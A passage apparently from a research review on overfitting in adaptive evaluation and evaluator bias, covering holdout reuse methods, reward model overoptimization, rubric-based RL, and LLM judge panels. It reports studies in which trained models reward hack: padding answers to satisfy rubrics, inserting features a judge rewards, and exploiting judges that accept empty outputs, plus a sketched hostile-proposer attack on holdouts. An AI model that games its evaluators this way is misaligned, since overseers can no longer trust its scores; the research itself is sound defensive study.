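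None of these beat the greedy rule over whole runs. With 16 questions, the Bayesian rule finished 2.1 points below it on fresh questions and select-then-confirm finished 1.6 points below, though neither difference is statistically clear. McNemar's test lowered scores on TREC by 7.4 points for the smaller model and 12.3 for the larger one, because few real improvements are as large as the test requires. At the 5% level with 16 questions, a new version must win at least five of the questions on which the two versions differ and lose none, which is a measured gain of 31 points.

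The greedy rule may also be stricter than it appears, because once it adopts a version with a lucky score, later versions have to beat that inflated score. Hu and Tang call this lock-in. In their data with 16 questions, the measured gain from a change adopted over an already selected version was 5.2 points too high, while their model for a fresh holdout predicted an overstatement of 9.7 points. This is consistent with lock-in, but they did not isolate the cause.

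Sun, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?*, set out to guarantee that every adopted change is a real improvement. Under their method, REUSE, the system that proposes changes learns only which candidate, if any, was promoted, and never sees scores or individual results. As in the transcript-counting bound, each possible history of decisions fixes the next candidates in advance, so REUSE can divide a total error budget α among all the comparisons that could occur.

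Suppose that K candidates compete in each round and that p promotions have happened before round t. Those promotions could have fallen in "t − 1 choose p" sets of rounds, and each could have gone to any of K candidates. In the current round there are K more comparisons to make. Each comparison gets the error allowance

δ = α · w · v / [ (t − 1 choose p) · K^(p+1) ],

where w = 1/[t(t + 1)] and v = 1/[(p + 1)(p + 2)]. The weights w add up to 1 over all rounds, and the weights v add up to 1 over all numbers of promotions. The total chance of any false promotion is therefore at most α, however long the search runs.

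To test a candidate, REUSE counts the cases on which the candidate and the current system get different results. If the candidate is no better, it wins each of these cases with a probability of at most one half. REUSE promotes the candidate if a fair coin would produce at least as many wins as the candidate had with a probability below half of δ. It uses the other half of δ for a guaranteed lower limit on the size of the improvement.

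With eight candidates per round and α = 0.05, a candidate in the first round needs 11 wins and no losses. In round 100, after three promotions, it needs 53 wins and no losses. Sun and colleagues prove that, for a broad class of rules, the required number of wins has to rise in roughly this way. A hostile proposer could adapt the majority attack to use promotion decisions instead of scores. It could attach a random quirk to each genuine improvement, learn from the promotions which quirks happen to score well on the holdout, and then submit all those quirks together with no true gain.

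Sun and colleagues tested REUSE on Covertype, a public dataset for predicting forest type from map data. In each of 200 rounds, a small language model proposed up to eight changes to a classifier. The researchers ran every method 30 times with a holdout of 2,000 cases and 30 times with 10,000. They judged each promotion on 50,000 fresh cases and counted it as false if the change did not raise accuracy on them. The table shows four of the eight methods with the smaller holdout.

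| Method | Promotions per run | False promotions in 30 runs | True gain at the end | Overstatement of that gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elite (edits one of the four top scorers) | 14.3 | 89 | 6.72 points | 0.47 points |
| Best of eight | 13.0 | 75 | 7.04 points | 0.43 points |
| Equal split of the error budget over 1,600 tests | 1.3 | 0 | 2.35 points | 0.21 points |
| REUSE | 3.2 | 0 | 7.02 points | 0.05 points |

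About 20.7% of Elite's promotions were false, while none of REUSE's roughly 96 were, though REUSE's true rate could still be as high as about 3%. The false promotions did little damage. The worst one in the table lowered accuracy by 1.1 points, and taking the best of eight each time produced a final classifier as good as REUSE's. On this task, the benefit of REUSE was a record of improvements that people could trust.

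Screening also accounts for some of REUSE's success. REUSE screens drafts on 20,000 separate development cases before it consults the holdout, and in a follow-up with ten runs it consulted the holdout only about four times per run. With so few tests, a candidate needs less evidence to be promoted. If each test covers a single candidate, the fourth test, after three promotions, requires only 14 wins and no losses. The other methods showed their proposers the development scores but made every promotion decision on the holdout, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of the error budget from that of the screening.

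### Separate data for choosing and reporting

Developers who only need an unbiased final score can leave the search unchanged and measure its result on different data. Hu and Tang scored the first and last instructions of each run on 64 questions that the loop had never used. This took 128 evaluations, a tenth of the 1,280 that a run with 16 holdout questions uses to score candidates. It removed the average bias of the reported gain and cut the typical error from 15.5 points to 5.7. That error is still as large as many real gains, and Hu and Tang estimate that detecting a gain of a few points would take several hundred questions.

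Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) propose a more elaborate method, SIREN, in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*. It reports the expected result of a whole tuning procedure.

1. The search ends, and SIREN freezes its shortlist of candidate prompts.
2. SIREN takes a separate pool of questions and splits it at random into two halves. It scores every prompt on one half and gives higher weights to prompts with higher scores.
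3. It measures the weighted average accuracy of the shortlist on the other half.
4. It repeats this over ten random splits and averages the results. A bootstrap, which randomly reweights the questions many times, gives a confidence interval that allows for the uncertainty in the weights.

The test used mathematics and law questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark, with eleven open-weight models and two tuning programs. The best prompt's score on the same pool was on average 1.0 to 3.1 points above the reference value, while SIREN's average error was at most 0.2 points. In 44 comparisons on mathematics with random search, the best-prompt score correctly showed whether tuning had beaten the default prompt 21 times, and SIREN's estimate did so 42 times.

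These figures exaggerate the winner's curse because the reference value comes from SIREN's own weighting rule, which favors more accurate prompts only slightly. Two prompts with accuracies of 25% and 35% get weights of about 47% and 53%, so the reference is close to the shortlist's average, and a prompt that is better than the others would beat it without any luck. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the differences can partly reflect different reporting rules.

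Another baseline gives a fairer estimate of the inflation. It picks the best prompt on one half of the pool and scores it on the other half, over ten splits. Its scores were 0.7 to 0.9 points lower than the best-prompt scores in all four combinations of subject and tuning program. That gap is probably close to the real inflation, although choosing with half of the questions also lowers its scores a little. SIREN's guarantee is also conditional on the finished search, so it does not cover how the shortlist might have differed in another run.

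Companies face the same problem with A/B tests, which show different versions of a product to randomly chosen customers. A company that ships the version with the best result and takes that result as the benefit is subject to the optimizer's curse. *Evaluating Decision Rules Across Many Weak Experiments* (2025) points out that running more experiments does not help, because the bias shrinks only with the number of customers in each one. It proposes dividing each experiment's customers into folds, choosing the winner on some folds and measuring its benefit on the others. A small bias remains because the decision rule chooses using data from fewer customers than it would have in practice, much as Shah and Li's method for LLM judges chooses with one mark fewer.

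Provenzano (2026), in *The Noise Is the Signal*, measured how large the bias can be at the online retailer Zalando. The outcomes the company cares about, such as a customer's spending over many years, take too long to measure in a short test, so it looks for a faster proxy. Provenzano had 262 past experiments and 69 candidate proxies. To isolate the bias, he kept the measured noise of each experiment and set every true effect to zero. He then applied a rule that a change ships if its estimated effect on the proxy is significantly positive, and recorded the estimated effect on the slow outcome as the rule's reward.

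The true reward was zero. When the proxy and the slow outcome were measured on the same customers, the median reward over the 69 proxies was +0.83 standard errors, and all 69 rewards were positive. When the decision to ship was based on one group of customers and the reward was measured on another, the median was +0.0008. The rule ships only when the proxy's error exceeds 1.96 standard errors, and errors that large average 2.34. If the slow outcome's error has a correlation of ρ with the proxy's, the average spurious reward is 2.34ρ, so the median of +0.83 corresponds to a ρ of about 0.36.

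The same split mattered with the real effects. Provenzano ranked the proxies on half of the experiments and checked how well the ranking predicted their rewards on the other half. The rank correlation was 0.56 with shared customers and 0.25 with separate customers. However, the proxies with the most shared error also tended to agree best with the slow outcome, and corrections that removed this error from the ranking made the ranking worse, so Provenzano removes it only from the reward.

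Separating the customers does not show whether the proxy is good. A proxy and long-term spending can move together across customers even if a change that raises the proxy does nothing for spending, which is the causal kind of Goodhart failure. Provenzano makes no causal claim. The evidence also comes from one company, and a few of the 262 experiments dominate it so heavily that the effective sample size for the typical proxy is only about ten. Results from one of the company's product areas carried over only partly to the other.

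### Why the estimates differ

Much of the disagreement comes from holdout size. The third column below gives the largest possible standard error of a single score, which is 50/√n points for a pass-or-fail metric on n examples.

| Search | Holdout cases | Largest standard error | Overstatement of the final score or gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hu and Tang, instruction rewriting | 16 | 12.5 points | 13 to 20 points |
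| Hu and Tang, instruction rewriting | 256 | 3.1 points | 1 to 5 points |
| Sun and colleagues, best of eight | 2,000 | 1.1 points | 0.43 points |
| Sun and colleagues, best of eight | 10,000 | 0.5 points | 0.15 points |
| Bertran and colleagues, one-bit feedback, classification | 5,000 to 50,000 | 0.2 to 0.7 points | 0.0 to 1.9 points |

The number of candidates mattered much less. Sun and colleagues' search could make up to 1,600 proposals and inflated the result by less than half a point, while Hu and Tang's loop made at most 80 and, with 16 questions, inflated the result by at least 13 points. Bertran and colleagues' largest difference, 1.9 points, fits this pattern less well. Two scores for a fixed model with 94% accuracy, each on 5,000 cases, would differ by about half a point through chance, so the larger difference suggests that at least one of their searches overfitted a little.

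The effect of richer feedback is harder to judge, because scores and decisions had similar effects. In Hu and Tang's main study, the model that wrote new instructions saw only the current instruction and some failures from a separate pool, so the holdout influenced it only through which version had won. That is almost as little feedback as REUSE gives, but it did not prevent the largest overstatement in the table, which occurred with 16 questions. Even with 256 questions, the transcript-counting bound for 20 such decisions is ±26 points. Bertran and colleagues' agents, by contrast, saw exact scores on thousands of cases and still overfitted very little. The large change came when the agents could read the cases themselves.

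Intent probably explains why ordinary searches stay so far below the worst case. The majority attack needs only scores, but its submissions are random guesses chosen to extract information. Researchers and agents trying to build a good model submit variations on a few sensible ideas, and those variations tend to get the same cases right. Bertran and colleagues changed both the agents' instructions and their access to the cases, so their experiment does not show how much an agent would overfit if it pursued a high score by any means but could see only the scores.

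## Experiments on evaluators under optimization

The experiments below reveal evaluator bias by tracking, during optimization, both the optimized score and a better measure of quality, usually a stronger judge or an exact check. Typically the two scores rise together at first and then diverge.

### A model in place of human judges

Developers had often seen reward models fail under heavy optimization, but measuring the failure takes many human judgments. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a model in place of the human judges. They used a reward model with 6 billion parameters from OpenAI's InstructGPT project to label the better answer in 100,000 pairs, then trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to predict these labels. They optimized a language model against one of the smaller models, the proxy, and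 recorded the 6-billion-parameter model's score, the gold reward, as optimization proceeded. Within the experiment, the gold reward is the intended objective G, and it is easy to measure.

They optimized in two ways, by best-of-n sampling and by reinforcement learning. In both, the proxy score kept climbing while the gold reward rose, peaked and fell. For best-of-n, the gold reward followed

d(α − βd),

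where α and β are constants fitted to each reward model and d measures how far the system's answers have moved from the starting model's (it is the square root of the KL divergence between the two). Gao and colleagues chose this formula from data on up to 1,000 answers per prompt, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

The formula peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. In best-of-n sampling, d grows slowly with n, because d² = ln n − (n − 1)/n. If the gold reward peaked at n = 100, n would have to reach about 5 million to cancel the whole gain. Reinforcement learning can reach a much larger d, because each step starts from the previous step's policy. The fitted curve for reinforcement learning is d(α − β ln d).

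Larger reward models and more training comparisons raised the gold reward and slowed its decline. A larger language model gained less from optimization, but the gap between its proxy and gold scores was almost the same. Gao and colleagues also held out a tenth of the comparisons to test the proxies, and found weak evidence that proxies with the same held-out loss are equally robust to optimization. A holdout may therefore help developers choose between reward models, although a good score on ordinary pairs did not prevent the later decline in gold reward.

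Gao and colleagues interpret their curves using Manheim and Garrabrant's four variants of Goodhart's law. They attribute the gold reward's slower early rise, relative to the proxy, to regressional Goodhart. They attribute most of the gold reward's later fall to extremal Goodhart, as optimization pushes answers outside the range on which the proxy was trained. A causal failure would look much like a regressional one in their data, and they expected no adversarial failures from models of that generation.

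The experiment did not test this mapping. If the proxy's errors were independent of quality and normally distributed, the gold reward would never stop rising, so the fall rules out that case. It does not rule out El-Mhamdi and Hoang's independent, heavy-tailed errors, under which the gold reward also rises and then drops, though never below the average of a random choice. If the gold reward drops below its starting level, the errors must depend on quality, and the fitted curves eventually drop that far.

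The gold model is also a weak stand-in for people. It has the same architecture as the proxies, and Gao and colleagues warn that the results might not carry over to real use because of this similarity. The experiment does not cover any difference between what human labelers choose and what they actually want.

### Training against a rubric

For open-ended questions, developers now often replace the reward model with a rubric, a list of weighted criteria for one prompt, such as "Lists at least three symptoms of X." An LLM, called the verifier, decides whether an answer meets each criterion, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria met. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) studies what happens when a model trains against this reward.

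In one experiment, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, was trained on about 12,500 medical prompts and, in separate runs, about 19,800 science prompts. The training method, GRPO, samples a group of answers to each prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. In each subject, one run was scored by a weak verifier, GPT-4o-mini, and one by a strong verifier, GPT-OSS-120B. Three more capable models, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, graded the same answers against the same rubrics as reference judges but took no part in training. On the model's answers before training, the weak verifier agreed with the majority of the reference judges on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of science criteria. The strong verifier agreed on 92% in both subjects.

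This design splits the evaluator bias into two parts. Write M for the average score from the training verifier and M_ref for the average score from the reference judges using the same rubrics. Then

M − G = (M − M_ref) + (M_ref − G)

M − M_ref measures verifier failure, in which the training verifier credits criteria the answer does not meet. M_ref − G measures the rubric's limitations, which remain even if the verifier applies every criterion correctly.

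### When the verifier is wrong

To track verifier failure, Mahmoud and colleagues graded answers to 300 test prompts every 25 training steps. At each check, they took the criteria that the training verifier had newly credited since the previous check and computed the weighted share that all three reference judges rejected. Under the weak verifier, this share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. Under the strong verifier, it stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science, with no upward trend. These figures are probably too low, because a credit counts as wrong only when all three judges reject it. Versions of the model with 14 and 32 billion parameters showed about the same rise in medicine.

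Part of the climb may occur because the measure counts only new credits, so mistaken credits that arrive at a steady rate make up more of the total once real improvement slows. The scores are a better guide to whether training still helped. In the medical run with the weak verifier, the verifier's own score on the test prompts kept rising to the end of training, while the reference judges' score rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250 and then fell to 0.36 by step 450.

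The pattern was similar on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians. The model trained with the weak verifier improved from 0.214 to 0.293 at step 200, then lost about a fifth of that gain by step 450. The model trained with the strong verifier peaked at 0.319 and ended at 0.316.

A developer relying on the holdout would have seen no reason to stop, because the weak verifier's score on fresh prompts was still rising.

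Mahmoud and colleagues had an LLM sort 53,447 mistaken credits by type.

- In 36%, the criterion required several elements and the answer supplied only some.
- In 35%, the verifier credited something the answer merely implied, or a claim without its required explanation.
- In 29%, the answer was on the right topic or named a related concept, but did not make the required claim.

The weak verifier made about seven times as many such mistakes as the strong one, but the mix of types was nearly the same for both and barely changed during training. Training therefore seems to have made existing errors more common without adding new kinds, which suggests a regressional failure more than an extremal one. The evidence is limited because the categories are so broad that a new exploit could be counted under an existing type. A causal failure is also possible because training changes the answers, and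 a model that learns to mention a topic can get credit meant for a specific claim about it.

Running three frontier judges at every check is expensive, and Mahmoud and colleagues propose a stopping signal that needs no judge. They sample ten answers to each question with the rubric in the model's prompt, then measure how much less probable those answers are when the model sees only the question. The difference shrinks as the model learns to satisfy the rubrics. In all four main runs, the signal correlated with the reference judges' score at 0.91 to 0.97 during training and peaked within 100 steps of that score's peak. The signal measures how closely the model's ordinary answers resemble answers written to satisfy the rubric, so it can't show whether the rubric's criteria are the right ones.

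### When the rubric is wrong

To measure the limitations of the rubric itself, Mahmoud and colleagues had the three reference judges compare answers from the starting and trained models in the medical run that used the strong verifier. With the rubric, the judges preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts. When they judged overall quality without it, they preferred the starting model on 78.4%. The next table gives their average ratings without the rubric, on a scale from 1 to 7.

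| Quality | Starting model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The rubrics help explain the pattern. About 90% of their weight is for including something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a format, and about 9% is for avoiding errors or unwanted content. It is easy to list what a good answer should mention but very hard to list every way it could mislead. During training, the share of criteria for including something that answers met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of criteria for avoiding something fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. The average answer grew from about 2,100 to 5,800 characters, and the number of false claims rose with length.

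A stronger verifier cannot fix gaps in the rubric. If a criterion asks for three symptoms, the verifier will correctly give full credit to an answer that lists them, even if the answer also contains several pages of padding and two errors that no criterion covers. Training with the strong verifier lowered the overall rating by 0.95 in medicine and 0.31 in science, compared with 2.26 and 1.65 with the weak verifier. But the strong verifier removed only the bias that came from misreading the rubric, and the judges still preferred the starting model in both subjects.

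These results depend on the judges' instructions, which said that an answer with many items and several errors should score below a shorter, accurate one. Some of the preference for the starting model was therefore built in. Whether reference judges stay reliable under this kind of optimization is a separate question. The explanation based on the rubric's weights also rests on a correlation, since Mahmoud and colleagues did not train on reweighted rubrics. It fits their results on HealthBench, where 22.5% of the weight depends on avoiding something and the trained model's overall rating fell by only 0.24.

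The failure could be causal, because the model adds content typical of good answers without becoming better informed. It could also be extremal, because the answers became nearly three times as long, and extra coverage may help up to a point and then hurt. The experiment cannot separate these explanations because length and content changed together. Lamparth and colleagues' experiment with a length penalty showed that penalizing length does not necessarily help.

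### Rubric Dropout

A fixed rubric rewards the same shortcut at every step, so Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, changed the target during training. They trained Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters on medical and science rubrics, again with GPT-4o-mini as the verifier. Every 20 steps, GPT-4o-mini and a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, both graded the model's answers to a separate set of questions.

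Without any countermeasure, the score that the stronger judge gave the 8-billion-parameter model on difficult HealthBench questions peaked at 31.2% near step 240 and then declined. The score from GPT-4o-mini, the weaker judge, kept rising to 72%, and the gap between the two grew from 29 to as much as 44 percentage points. On science questions, the stronger judge's score fell about 22 points from its peak. The test questions came from a different source than the training prompts, so no holdout guarantee would have covered that change. But both judges graded the same answers, so the change of questions alone cannot explain why their scores diverged.

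Yang and colleagues argue that a biased judge could not produce this pattern, because a fixed bias shifts a curve up or down by a constant and cannot bend it. This holds only if the bias is the same for every answer. A judge that consistently gives long lists lower scores would also produce a falling curve if the model wrote longer and longer lists. Yang and colleagues accept that the curves alone cannot rule out errors that change with the model, so they looked at the answers. Late in training, the model wrote mostly repeated headers and placeholder lists, and every science answer ran to the length limit. This makes real decline the more likely explanation.

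The remedy, Rubric Dropout, removes a random 30% to 50% of the criteria from the reward at each step. All 16 answers to a prompt lose the same criteria, so their scores remain comparable, and tests always use the full rubric. A trick that satisfies one criterion then raises the reward only some of the time, while a better answer satisfies most criteria whichever ones remain. With the 8-billion-parameter model, 50% dropout raised the stronger judge's average score over steps 400 to 600 from 28.2% to 30.1% in medicine and from 50.4% to 57.4% in science.

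Dropout slowed the decline but did not stop it. On science questions, the stronger judge's score fell 16.4 points from its peak with dropout and 21.5 without it, and the peak scores hardly differed. This is about what one would expect, because dropout reshuffles the rubric's existing criteria but cannot add a missing one or correct the verifier.

Near-duplicate criteria weaken the method further. If two criteria cover the same thing and each has a 50% chance of removal, both are removed only a quarter of the time. Removing similar criteria together improved the stronger judge's scores again. Yang and colleagues also tested a method that gives more weight to the criteria that best separate the answers in a group. In medicine it scored 27.0%, below ordinary training, possibly because it puts more pressure on the criteria that the model is learning to game.

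### Which errors training exploits

An evaluator can be wrong quite often without doing much harm. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, surveyed 58 studies of training against automatic checks and concluded that the structure of the errors matters more than their rate. If a verifier passes 20% of wrong answers and fails 20% of right ones at random, right answers receive an average reward of 0.8 and wrong ones 0.2, so training is slower but still moves in the right direction. In one study they cite, a model trained with rewards reversed on 40% of its questions scored 72.0% on a mathematics test, compared with 75.9% with clean rewards. However, a different model collapsed when 30% were reversed.

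Errors that a model can trigger are far more dangerous than random errors, which affect all candidates alike, because the model can exploit the evaluator's bias. In another study that Gupta and Joshi cite, the checker wrongly rewarded any answer containing the word "python", and the model's pass rate ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under a clean checker. A trigger that worked only half the time did not cause a similar drop.

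*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) presents CHERRL, a testbed in which the researchers add a known bias to the reward. One judge grades the answer against the rubric, and another adds 0.5 to the reward if the answer contains a single chosen feature. The features were particular words, phrases of blessing, self-praise and a particular layout. Wang and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model on instruction-following prompts (VerInstruct) and on medical prompts (HealthBench), with one feature per run.

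In six of the eight runs, the rewarded feature became more common and the total reward rose while the ordinary judge's score stalled or fell. Wang and colleagues used an odds ratio to measure how the feature related to success in the first 60 steps, before any exploitation. A value above 1 means successful answers had the feature more often than unsuccessful ones.

| Prompts | Rewarded feature | Odds ratio at the start | Step at which exploitation began |
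|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | Blessings | 1.02 | 68 |
| Medical | Particular words | 0.91 | 91 |
| Instruction-following | Particular words | 1.09 | 116 |
| Instruction-following | Layout | 0.86 | 301 |
| Medical | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 |
| Instruction-following | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 |

Features that accompanied good answers spread sooner, probably because training reinforced the two together, but six runs are too few to establish a rule. A link with quality is not necessary, since self-praise accompanied worse answers at the start and training still found it eventually. The layout spread slowly once training had found it. When Wang and colleagues directly asked the starting model for each feature, it produced the layout in 66% of attempts and the other three in at least 95%.

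These failures are mainly causal, because the model inserts a feature that earns reward but does not improve the answer. Wang and colleagues also trained models without the extra reward, which makes the experiment unusually good evidence that the evaluator caused the damage. On a separate test of instruction following, training with the ordinary judge raised the score from 31.7 to 33.3, while training with a rewarded feature lowered it to between 23.7 and 27.3. However, the ordinary judge is also an LLM and has its own biases, which the experiment cannot detect.

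### Predicting the first flaw

In two of CHERRL's eight runs, training never exploited the rewarded feature. Wang and colleagues suspect that the feature was too rare in the model's answers for training to find. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) turns this idea into a prediction that a flaw in a judge can shape training only if the model produces the pattern that triggers it and the judge accepts the result. Lyu, Zhao and Qin multiply the rates at which these two things happen and call the product the pattern's exposure.

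Suppose each training step collects 256 answers. One pattern of wrong answer appears in 2% of them and the judge accepts it 60% of the time, so it earns about 3.1 false rewards per step. Another appears in only 0.5% and the judge accepts it 90% of the time, so it earns about 1.2. An audit that measured only the judge's acceptance rates would rank the second pattern as the bigger problem, although the first earns more false rewards because it appears more often.

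Lyu and colleagues tested this on mathematics problems whose answers are whole numbers. Seven LLM judges compared the model's answer with the correct one. Some of these judges accept absurd answers, such as a lone opening brace or the words "Thought process:" alone. Before training, the researchers measured how often each judge accepted 14 such patterns and how often the model produced them. During training, they identified wrong answers with an exact checker that played no part in the reward, so measuring G did not require another LLM.

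In 12 of the 36 main runs, the model learned to exploit a flaw. The pattern with the highest exposure was exploited first in all 12. The pattern that the judge accepted most often came first in only six, and the pattern that the model produced most often in only two. Doubling the exposure roughly halved the number of steps before exploitation began, which is consistent with a pattern needing a few hundred rewards before the model starts to exploit it.

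High accuracy on ordinary answers did not protect the judge from being exploited. One judge had a balanced accuracy of 97.9% on the model's own answers, and training exploited it in all three runs on hard problems. The model it was made from scored only 93.3%, and training exploited it in one run of three. A large enough holdout of ordinary answers can measure this accuracy to any precision, but it contains almost none of the answers that exploit the judge.

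When Lyu and colleagues added a rule that rejected the first pattern the model exploited, the model switched to another, so the rule delayed exploitation by only 10 or 20 steps in runs of 300 steps. Exposure also predicts only which flaw the model exploits first. Once one pattern appears in most of the model's answers, a second can replace it if the judge accepts the second even more often and the model still produces it occasionally.

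All the exploitation happened on hard problems. GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward from each answer's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation, so an accepted answer gets a larger advantage when fewer answers are accepted. In a group of eight, that advantage is about 1.9 when the judge accepts 20% of the answers and about 0.7 when it accepts 64%. On a hard problem, an answer that exploits the judge may be the only one accepted, and training then reinforces it strongly.

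The main weakness is that Lyu and colleagues had to plant the patterns. Only 19 of 174,760 answers from the untouched model contained any of them, so they first fine-tuned the model on examples that included them. Planted patterns made up about a quarter of these examples in the main runs and 3% to 3.8% in a follow-up, where exposure correctly predicted the first pattern exploited in all six runs. Without planted patterns, the model exploited nothing within 300 training steps. The study therefore shows which available flaw gets exploited, but not how a flaw becomes available. It also covers only one model, with 1.5 billion parameters, and only tricks that were already known.

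There is no sign that the model was trying to deceive anyone, although an empty answer that fools a judge looks like the adversarial variant of Goodhart's law. Training amplified a few lucky answers, much as Demski and Garrabrant expect of a search that happens to include adversarial strategies. The judge's bias was also largest on worthless answers, and bias that depends on quality in this way can make selection worse than a random choice.

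The same thing can happen without any training. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) describes a production system in which a search over prompts rewrote the instructions for finding defects. After one rewrite, the share of explanations that an LLM judge approved rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, because the explanations now used vocabulary that the judge was more likely to approve. This is a causal failure, but a milder one than those in the training runs, because the system's precision in identifying defects did not change. It is a single example without a controlled comparison.

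Wahi also warns against treating distance from the starting model as a measure of danger, because a small change may be enough to exploit a large scoring error. Lyu and colleagues' patterns are an example, since the model already produced them before reinforcement learning began. Gao and colleagues' explanation of the falling gold reward instead depends on errors growing as the answers become less like those the evaluator was trained on.

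### Leaving the training data

A protein search gives a cleaner example of errors that grow with distance from the training data. In *Janus*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) used published measurements of green fluorescent protein, a jellyfish protein that biologists use as a glowing marker. They trained a low-compute model on sequences close to the natural one to predict fluorescence, froze it, and used it to guide a search over a wider range of sequences. As the search moved away from the training data, the predicted score rose to about 5.6 while the measured fluorescence fell to about 2.9.

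This is the extremal variant, and the evidence for it is more direct than in the language-model experiments because Liu and colleagues tracked distance from the training data along with both scores. The evidence is still not decisive, because distance and optimization increased together. Some of the gap could come from selecting sequences that the model happened to overrate, regardless of their distance from the training data. Liu and colleagues present the search only as an illustration. The frozen model would probably have scored well on held-out sequences from the same neighbourhood as the training data, since its errors appeared in the region the search later reached.

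Janus, the system built in response, keeps revising its proxy evaluators as real results come in, and uses them only to decide which candidates get a real evaluation. A candidate can become a parent of later ones, or count as the best so far, only after a real evaluation confirms it. In five design tasks, such as battery charging and network control, where the real evaluation was a simulation, Janus reached 99% of a comparison system's final improvement with 59% fewer real evaluations on average. The comparison system had no proxy evaluators and ran a real evaluation on every candidate it scored.

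## Tests with a second evaluator or fresh human labels

Scoring the winner on fresh cases reveals sampling error because those cases had no influence on the search. Developers can check for evaluator bias in a similar way by scoring the winner with a judge that the search never used, as Mahmoud and colleagues did with three reference judges. Garrabrant advised checking one proxy with a second on the condition that their errors are independent, but the errors of LLM judges are often correlated.

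Comparing two judges shows only the bias that they don't share. In the support example, the judge passes 83% of the chatbot's answers, while careful human graders would pass 70%. A second judge that also overrated polite, confident answers might pass 82%. The developers would then see a one-point difference and trust a score that is 13 points too high.

The two judges' mistakes also have to be independent on the answers that the search ends up with. Two judges may make unrelated mistakes on ordinary answers but both overrate one rare kind of answer, and a search that finds such answers may produce little else.

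### Errors that a panel shares

Averaging several judges is a common defence, and Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, work out how much it helps. They treat each judge's score as the answer's quality, plus an offset for the prompt, plus an error that depends on the answer. The offset is the same for every answer to a prompt, so it doesn't affect which one wins. If J judges have errors of variance σ² and the average correlation between two judges' errors is ρ, the error of the panel's average score has variance

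σ²·(1/J + ρ(J − 1)/J).

If the errors of J judges each have variance σ² and pairwise correlation ρ, the variance of their average error falls towards zero as the panel grows when the judges are independent, but never below σ²/2 when ρ = 0.5. The panel's average error has the same variance as that of J/(1 + (J − 1)ρ) independent judges.

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) measured how many independent judges a panel of nine frontier models from seven developers is equivalent to. The models answered 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another, and Kohli counted the majority view of 100 human annotators as correct. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39, which makes the panel equivalent to 2.2 independent judges. Even an unlimited number of such models would be equivalent to only 2.6. The panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time,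 against 71.8% for the best single model and a predicted 94% for independent voters with the same individual error rates. More sophisticated ways of weighting the votes closed at most 11% of the gap between 72.0% and 94%, even when Kohli gave them the correct answers. All nine models were wrong on 51 of the questions, while fewer than one such question would be expected if their errors were independent. Two further sets of questions and a test of preferences between chatbot answers also gave between 2.0 and 2.5 effective votes.

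Disagreement between judges doesn't reveal the error they share. In Afrin and Shihab's model, the expected disagreement is proportional to 1 − ρ, so it measures only the part of the error that averaging removes. They also prove that no analysis of the judges' scores alone can recover the shared error. For any feature of the answers, such as a confident tone, the scores would be the same if it added to true quality or if it added nothing but every judge overrated it by the same amount.

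Their main theorem limits what a search can gain from these errors. Suppose developers generate K answers to a prompt and keep the one with the highest average score. Leaving out the prompt's offset, the winner's expected overstatement is at most

√(2v·ln K),

where v is the variance of the panel's average error if the errors are normally distributed. The winner's expected quality is below that of the best of the K answers by at most twice this amount. The proof resembles the union bound for holdouts, with judges' errors on K answers in place of sampling errors on N candidates. However, more test cases would not reduce v. The next table shows the limit for K = 100 when each judge's error has a standard deviation of 0.1.

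| Panel | Standard deviation of the average error | Limit on expected overstatement |
|---|---|---|
| One judge | 0.100 | 0.30 |
| Four judges, ρ = 0.5 | 0.079 | 0.24 |
| Unlimited judges, ρ = 0.5 | 0.071 | 0.21 |
| Four independent judges | 0.050 | 0.15 |

The theorem assumes that errors average zero over the candidates and have tails no heavier than a normal distribution's. This excludes the power-law errors that did the most damage in El-Mhamdi and Hoang's analysis. For an adaptive search, the assumption must hold for each new candidate given the search history. If a search finds that all the judges favor citations and requests more of them, the next candidate's expected error is above zero and the guarantee no longer holds. Afrin and Shihab acknowledge that their result does not cover training where this can happen. The theorem therefore covers errors that favor an answer by chance in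 a stable pool, which is roughly the regressional form of Goodhart's law.

Developers also need a value for v, which they can't get from the judges. If they measure errors against one stronger judge, that judge's noise enters every estimated error, and they can't distinguish it from an error the whole panel shares. Two reference judges with independent errors would solve this, because the noise cancels when developers multiply the two sets of estimated errors and average the products. But in Afrin and Shihab's tests, the scores of two reference reward models from different developers had a correlation of 0.42 on mathematics and −0.21 on open-ended prompts, so at least one of them measured quality poorly on the open-ended prompts.

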